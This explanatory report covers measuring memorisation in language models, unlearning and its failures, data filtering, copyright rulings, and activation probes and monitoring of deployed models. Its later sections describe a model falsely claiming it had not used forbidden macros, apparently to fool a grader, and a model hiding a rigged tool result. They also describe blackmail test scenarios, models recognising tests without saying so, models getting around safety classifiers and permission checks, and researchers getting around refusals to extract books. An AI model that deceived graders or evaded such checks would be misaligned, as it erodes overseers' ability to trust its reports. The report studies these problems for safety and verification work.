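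The result also depends on the length of the passage and on how the system chooses its words. If each correct token has a probability of 0.98, a model that samples from its predicted probabilities would reproduce a 1,000-token passage only about twice in a billion attempts, while one that always picks the most likely token would reproduce it every time. A developer who reports that a model "did not recite" a text has to say which method the model used.

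### Why the test needs text the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%. That threshold means little without measuring how high p gets for text the model cannot have memorised, because a fluent model might predict a clichéd passage quite well without having seen it.

They therefore ran the same test on books published in 2025, after the training data for Meta's Llama 3.1 models ends. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the about 62,000 overlapping sequences they tested from one novel had a probability above 10⁻¹³ per cent, a trillionth of the threshold. So the threshold is very cautious, and the method probably misses a good deal of memorised text.

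A second control used Phi-4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the test found only four short extractable passages. They contained famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which Phi-4 had presumably learned from other sources. Extraction can therefore show that a model has memorised some words without showing which document they came from, and a developer who deletes one book from the training data may leave its best-known passages in the model.

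For ordinary text, Morris and colleagues estimate memorisation by comparing the model under test with a large reference model. If the reference model needs 180 bits to encode a passage and the tested model needs only 120, they count the 60-bit difference as memorised, because general knowledge of language should have helped the reference model at least as much. The method undercounts if the reference model has also memorised the passage.

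### Whole books in open models

Cooper and colleagues applied their test to 200 books and 14 models with publicly available weights. They moved through each book 10 characters at a time and calculated p for the sequence at each step. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 titles that circulated through file sharing and that several developers used for training.

The table gives the share of a book's text that lies in at least one continuation with the stated probability. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

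| Model and book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A text can evidently be in the training data even when this test can recover almost none of it. A developer also cannot rule out memorisation of a particular book by reporting a low average over many texts. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 sequences were extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, yet the model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*.

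Whether a search finds stored text can depend heavily on the length of the prompt. With 50 tokens of the true text as a prompt, about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B. With 800 tokens, nearly 80% was, so most of what the shorter prompts missed was stored in the weights. The gains levelled off as prompts grew longer, though, and large parts of some books never passed the threshold for extraction.

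These tests recover fragments, and each fragment needs a piece of the real book as a prompt. For *Harry Potter*, Cooper and colleagues also tried to recover the whole text from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from only its first few words. They searched for high-probability continuations and inserted a chapter heading whenever the model stopped. This produced an almost exact copy, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

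### Whole books in deployed systems

Commercial systems are harder to test because users usually cannot see token probabilities, and developers train the models to refuse and filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system a short passage from the beginning of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Two did so directly, and the other two did so only after the researchers got around their refusals.

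Without access to probabilities, Ahmed and colleagues compared the output with the book. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. By this measure, they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest single passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
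| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

We can't use these figures to rank the systems, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each. The book is also atypical, since most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Newer models have replaced all four, but the study is still good evidence that safeguards on a deployed system can hide a lot of memorised text.

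GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and repeated requests it had refused. The same request could fail at first and succeed later. A refusal is therefore evidence about the safeguards, but very weak evidence about what the weights store.

Ahmed and colleagues also included a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the systems to have learned it. None could continue its opening, but none could continue the opening of *The Duchess War* either, a 2012 novel that is in Books3. The systems' outputs alone therefore did not distinguish a book that may well have been in the training data from one that could not have been.

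A search for exact wording can also miss content that a model stores in another form. When asked to continue *A Game of Thrones*, GPT-4.1 produced no passage that met the standard for extraction, but it wrote scenes with the right characters and plot. This result would not support a developer's claim that the model no longer contains the story.

### Membership inference

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data, without making the model reproduce it. In its simplest form, a researcher measures the model's prediction error on the text and infers that the text was in the training data if the error is below a threshold. The method can work when extraction fails, as it did in some of the small models that Morris and colleagues trained.

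They nevertheless predict that it will fail for the average training item in most modern language models. In their experiments, membership became easier to detect as models grew and harder to detect as datasets grew. Developers now use datasets so large that, if this trend holds, a typical item's membership can't be detected.

Limited capacity explains why. The earlier estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters was about 0.002 bits per training token, which gives a passage of 64 tokens only 0.12 bits. Suppose that passages of this length commonly differ in predictability by 30 bits because some are plainer than others. A saving of 0.12 bits is too small to detect against that variation, so the researcher cannot tell a passage the model has seen from a slightly plainer one it has not.

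This prediction is about the average text, and Llama 3.1 70B has memorised *1984* far more thoroughly than average. Membership inference may still work well for heavily memorised texts. For other texts, a "not a member" result is almost worthless as proof that the text was absent from the training data, because the test would often give the same result for texts that were in it.

### Unlearning and the retraining test

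*Unlearning* methods alter a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows certain content. Their developers usually test them by asking the model about that content. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, argue that such tests cannot distinguish removal from concealment, and propose a stricter definition of removal. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should not differ predictably from those the same procedure would have produced had the true year been 1949.

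Nobody can check this directly, since it would require a world with different facts. Deeb and Roger therefore look for information that remains by retraining the model on some of the "removed" facts:

1. They collect facts that do not help to predict one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply the unlearning method to all of them.
2. They retrain the model on four-fifths of these facts.
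3. They test it on the remaining fifth, which the retraining did not include.

If the model can then answer the remaining questions, the retraining cannot have taught it those answers. They must still have been in the weights, and the retraining undid whatever was suppressing them.

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One increased the model's error on the unwanted facts, another trained it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disturbed its activations on the unwanted topic. When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, retraining brought accuracy on facts learned in the original training back to at least 88% of what the untreated model achieved after the same retraining. Stronger unlearning did not solve the problem. In one experiment, the facts still came back after Deeb and Roger raised RMU's strength until accuracy on questions about knowledge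 the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of guessing.

Two controls make these results convincing. Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the remaining birthdays reached only 31.2%, not far above guessing, so retraining does not create the knowledge it appears to reveal. They also trained the birthdays into only the first half of a model's layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half, so they knew that the facts had survived. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

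The methods looked much better on facts that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate on invented birthdays was below 35%. That is close to the minimum possible, because guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so the recovery rate would be at least 25% even after complete removal. Tests on recently added facts may therefore make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

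In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion with simpler methods. Rephrasing a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy on supposedly unlearned material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance, even though that data was unlikely to have taught the model the missing answers.

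Passing the retraining test does not prove that facts were removed. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss hidden facts if a method hides each one in a different part of the network, because retraining that uncovers some facts would then not uncover the others. The test also needs a set of independent facts, so it is hard to apply to a general skill such as programming.

### Has looking inside the model helped?

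Reading a model's activations after unlearning has sometimes made information seem to have been removed when it was still there. Deeb and Roger report that linear probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, although suitable prompts can still elicit the information. Poor probe performance is expected because RMU scrambles the activations that the probes read.

Editing the weights has not settled the matter either, since Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their curvature edit erased the memorised text.

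Token probabilities have been more useful because they reveal memorised passages that a few samples of text would miss. The tester needs access to the probabilities but does not have to interpret them. Retraining requires more access, since the tester must be able to change the weights, but the tester still judges the result by the model's answers. In the published tests of unlearning described above, these methods found what ordinary questions had missed, while probes added little. Internal tools did better in some audits of planted secrets, where the aim was to find an unknown secret rather than to certify that a known one had been removed.

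A probe could still show that the removal had failed, regardless of what the model answered, if it could predict supposedly removed birthdays for people who were not in the probe's training set. If the probe could not predict them, that would not show that the removal had worked.

### Filtering before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep knowledge out of a model from the start. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents on biology that could help someone misuse pathogens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 to 9% of the total. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and restored those it judged harmless.

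In 2024, Deeb and Roger called it impractical to filter such large datasets and train again. O'Brien and colleagues later found that filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The bigger limitation is that a developer has to train a new model, so the method cannot repair an existing one.

The standard test of this knowledge has four options per question, and always picking the longest one would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a further test, they showed the models only the question and compared the probability of each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test, and their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

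They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the topic, over 10,000 steps. They report that researchers could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models' scores did not rise much at any point in the training. This is strong evidence that the models had no hidden knowledge that a little training could release, although a rise would not have proved that they did, because the text itself teaches the topic.

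A comparison using ordinary Wikipedia text is easier to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model a treatment called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on an unwanted topic, and then fine-tuned it on the Wikipedia text. The fine-tuning quickly undid the protection, but the same fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the topic. The unfiltered model had therefore still stored the knowledge after circuit breaking, while the filtered models apparently had little of it stored.

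Filtering lets a developer use the training data as evidence, as well as the finished model. Other people can search a dataset for a text, which they cannot do with weights. But they have to trust that the developer used that dataset, and a blocklist can miss documents that use unexpected terms. A model can also infer something that no document states, as the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues did.

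A model that never learned certain information can still use it if the prompt supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on the questions. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied text. A developer may therefore be able to support the claim that a model never stored certain knowledge, but not the claim that it cannot use that knowledge when given it.

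### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, a German court and an English court each ruled on whether a trained model contained copies of the works it had learned from. They reached opposite conclusions, based on different evidence and different laws.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German society that manages music rights sued over the lyrics of nine songs. According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the society argued that OpenAI's language models had memorised the lyrics and that chatbots based on the models reproduced them. The Munich Regional Court I upheld the copyright claims, treating both the memorised lyrics in the model and the chatbot's outputs as copies.

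The technical evidence was the kind Cooper and colleagues measure. Ahmed and colleagues cite the case as an example of extraction with simple prompts. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a statement that the probabilities of the memorised tokens were "often close to 100%". At 99% per token, a model would reproduce a 50-token passage in about 60% of attempts. OpenAI relied on an exception in German law for text and data mining, but the court held that memorised lyrics serve no continuing text and data mining purpose.

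The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics "both in the model and in outputs", and to pay damages. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a model but still placed that duty on the provider. The firm suggests output filters, among other measures. An output filter could stop the chatbot from printing the lyrics but would leave the copy in the model, and the retraining tests suggest that unlearning might also leave it there. Training a new model without the lyrics would be more reliable, provided that the training data also excluded the many other web pages that quote them.

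*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the model was trained in the United Kingdom. Getty still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. On 4 November, the High Court accepted that an intangible object such as a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not.

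The court based this on how the model learns. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI*, the court found that training on the photographs had altered the weights, which learned patterns and features but did not store the pictures' visual information. The court wrote that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy", as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025).

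The contrast between learning patterns and storing copies is too sharp to describe neural networks in general. Llama 3.1 70B learned only probabilities for the next token, and those were enough to regenerate a novel. But Getty's central argument was that the model was an infringing copy as soon as it existed, because making it had involved copying, so the argument did not depend on recovering a photograph from the weights. CMS notes that Stable Diffusion did reproduce some of Getty's watermarks, which led to a narrow finding on trade marks. Because a watermark appears on many pictures, reproducing it shows that the model learned the mark, but not that it stored any particular photograph.

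The rulings disagree less about the technology than they appear to. The Munich court had evidence that particular lyrics could be recovered from particular models, while the High Court rejected a claim about what a model is as a result of its training. Cooper and colleagues found that the same model can hold nearly all of one book and almost none of another, which supports treating the question separately for each work.

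MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, which takes its case to the Munich Higher Regional Court and possibly on to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that in the same month the English judge gave Getty permission to appeal against her copyright finding but refused Stability AI permission to appeal on trade marks. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. If that argument succeeds, a developer could be liable in England even if nobody can extract anything from its model, and proof that the weights hold no copy would not be a complete defence.

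## What do developers monitor in practice, and what can they conclude from it?

Developers who cannot prove that a model lacks certain content can still watch for signs that the model is using it. On live systems, they run small probes on activations, because slower methods would cost too much or delay replies. They reserve lenses and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for selected transcripts, mostly in audits before release.

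### Why probes are cheap

A language model already computes its activations to answer a user, so a probe that reads them adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much for Google's open Gemma 3 models. A linear probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

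### Long prompts in Gemini

Google DeepMind runs probes on user-facing versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes in this study read the user's prompt, not the model's reply.

The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so it can miss a short harmful request in a large body of code. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the average is 4.5, which would set off an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

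Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem, but it gives longer prompts more chances to set off a false alarm. If every stretch of ten harmless tokens has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has about a 9% chance. Kramár and colleagues compromised by calculating a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then taking the highest of these averages.

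The table shows error rates on prepared test sets. For the rewritten attacks, another model had disguised each request as part of a story.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
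| Chosen probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

A developer who tested the first probe only on short prompts would not have learned that it misses nearly every long attack. Kramár and colleagues trained all three probes in the table without long prompts. Another type of probe also worked when trained on long prompts, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it this way took 22 times the resources.

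The chosen probe is much weaker against rewritten attacks, and it missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. They recommend combining a probe with a language model that examines only the uncertain cases. One such combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. This error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a lower error does not necessarily mean that more attacks were caught.

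### Two stages in Claude

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a similar system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their probe scores the reply as the model writes it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

Such a probe is hard to train because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give high-scoring positions much more weight. A position that scores 2 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe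 can score the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty.

The developers tested the system on a month of real traffic in a *shadow deployment*, in which a new system normally scores conversations without controlling the replies. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about 40 times less compute than an earlier design in which a language model checked every exchange.

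The 0.05% is the share of exchanges the system flagged, not an error rate, because nobody knows how many of those exchanges were harmful. It also doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed. To test the system's resistance to attack, Cunningham and colleagues had people spend about 1,736 hours trying to get past it. In roughly 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one method that extracted detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked for all eight. They had found five such methods in 569,000 attempts on the previous version. That rate would yield one or two in 198,000 attempts, so finding one does not establish that the new system is harder to break. The evidence that it uses less compute is much stronger.

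### What an alarm means when true cases are rare

Even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 100,000 is a true case, and a probe detects 90% of true cases and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. Ten million conversations contain 100 true cases. The probe detects 90 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct.

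A second stage can improve this considerably. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones, reviewers receive 81 true cases and about 100 false ones. This assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If both react to the same harmless phrases, many more false alarms get through. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, their probe's scores correlated less with a language model's scores than two language models' scores did with each other. This is another reason to combine a probe with a classifier that reads the text.

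In this example, 19 true cases never reach a reviewer. The developer could check conversations without an alarm for the 10 that the probe missed, but only about 1 in a million of those conversations is a true case. This makes error rates on live traffic hard to measure, so developers have to rely on test attacks that may not resemble real ones.

A live probe also reveals little about a model's stored knowledge, since a cyberattack probe may be silent only because nobody asked about cyberattacks.

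### Explaining odd behaviour before release

In an audit, researchers can spend hours on a single conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in such an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

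The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on its own answer, rather than setting out to deceive. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked part of this account with *attribution graphs*, which estimate how strongly particular features influence an output. The graphs also showed the model calculating the answer early and relying on it more than on the tool's result.

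The NLA produced a more worrying result in an audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its program claiming that it had not. The NLA's output described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. The false line is visible in the program, but the motive is inferred from the NLA's output, and the NLA's error rate for this kind of claim is unknown.

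### Unspoken awareness of being tested

If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, its good results are poor evidence of how it behaves in normal use. A model may write in its reasoning that it could be in a test, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

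To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe them. A grader judged whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one description did. They compared transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine ability tests with transcripts from ordinary use.

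The rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 tests. In 7 of those 10, the model's own text contained no mention of being tested. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the model for programming, both about designing tests.

The researchers treat this 4% as an approximate level of background noise. But with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a test result only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

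The percentages also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If 1% of the descriptions in each transcript refer to a test, about 39% of transcripts would count as aware when 50 tokens are sampled, and about 87% when 200 are. A reading of 20% therefore does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the readings only to compare tests or conditions.

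The method can also miss awareness that the model has openly expressed. In the blackmail test, the model's responses mentioned a test more often than the NLA readings did. The relevant passage was usually a small part of a long response, so the 50 random tokens often missed it. Even the descriptions of tokens near the passage did not mention a test.

### Checking the readings without a right answer

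Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether the readings changed in the expected direction. For example, they compared readings from tests with readings from ordinary use.

The researchers also compared activations on a prompt that said the model was being tested with activations on a similar prompt that did not. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the NLA readings in all six tests, and subtracting it lowered them. This confirms that the NLA responds to that direction in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the NLA detects representations of being tested that arise without intervention, because the researchers added this signal themselves.

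They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. The readings fell or stayed the same in every test, although several of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. But the new prompts also contained fewer signs of an exam, so the NLA may have been describing only the style of the text. A model can also recognise a well-known exam format without suspecting a trap, and it may then behave exactly as it would with a customer.

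Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test would be simpler, but the question could lead it to look for clues it had ignored earlier, and a deceptive model might lie. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that an NLA is less prone to both problems because it reads a single activation recorded during the original response.

### Suppressing the recognition of a test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. During safety tests, the Jacobian lens had shown words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the representations behind these words, the model could show harmful tendencies that it had not shown before.

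The most direct explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But the model may also use a representation such as "fictional" for other purposes, and removing it may disturb those too. Removing unrelated representations of similar strength would show how much bad behaviour results from the disturbance itself. Even then, the changed model is in an artificial state, so the result is a reason to doubt the test but doesn't predict how often the model would misbehave in normal use.

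Anthropic has also reportedly included this kind of experiment in its reports on new models. In April 2026, suppressing Claude Opus 4.7's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more sharply than it had in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic considered the result moderately concerning but still released the model.

### How much weight system cards give to internal evidence

Developers publish their test results for a new model in a report called a *system card*. In the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment.

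By September, such analyses were routine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a section on "white-box" analyses, which examine the model's internals. The section takes up about four of the nearly 50 pages on alignment, in a part about how reliable the rest of the assessment is. Internal evidence therefore serves mainly to check the behavioural tests. The main findings in the card's summary come from automated conversations with the model, monitoring of its use inside the company and an incident during external testing.

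The same card raises Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to readings of the model's activations.

OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring its models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it also needs other ways to audit models. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now".

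The problem also affects measurements of test awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model thinks about being graded or monitored by counting only what the model writes in its chain of thought. This method would have missed the seven tests in which only the NLA detected signs of awareness in Opus 4.6. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

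Monitoring during use has the same limit. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, such as running code, for signs of misaligned behaviour. Through its own monitoring, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it examined, and found no sabotage or long-term deception. How reassuring these findings are depends on how much of this behaviour the monitoring would catch, and Anthropic considers the model unusually good at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection.

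### What an outsider can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can test an interpretability method on a model whose weights are public. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, and the website Neuronpedia lets people try these NLAs and the Jacobian lens. Outsiders can therefore plant a secret in an open model, look for it with the released tools and publish the result even if it is unfavourable.

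They cannot do the same with Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 Astra, because the developers do not publish the weights or activations.

| Claim by a developer | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| An NLA can detect unspoken awareness of a test | Whether the method works on open models | The readings on Opus 4.6 |
| Suppressing test recognition changes behaviour | Whether a similar experiment works on open models | The result on the closed model |
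| A live system flags 0.05% of traffic | Whether it blocks their own prompts | The rate on other people's conversations |
| A probe misses 3% of long attacks | Whether the design works on public data | The result on Google's own test set |

If a method works on an open model, similar claims about a closed model are more plausible, but this does not confirm them. The closed model may be larger, trained differently, or represent the same idea in another way. Developers also choose which transcripts and tools to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how often a tool produced nothing useful.

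Using several evaluators does not solve this if they are too similar. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, points out that most of the card's evaluators came from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates the model's awareness of being tested. It finds some of the card's conclusions more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that the model is unsafe.

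Some outsiders get more access than the public. The research organisation METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, and government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States tried to break versions of the Claude classifiers. Anthropic itself still ran most of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card. Testing a model's answers or safeguards does not verify a claim about its internal state. To verify such a claim, an independent group would need the activations, the tool used to read them and the freedom to choose its own test conversations.
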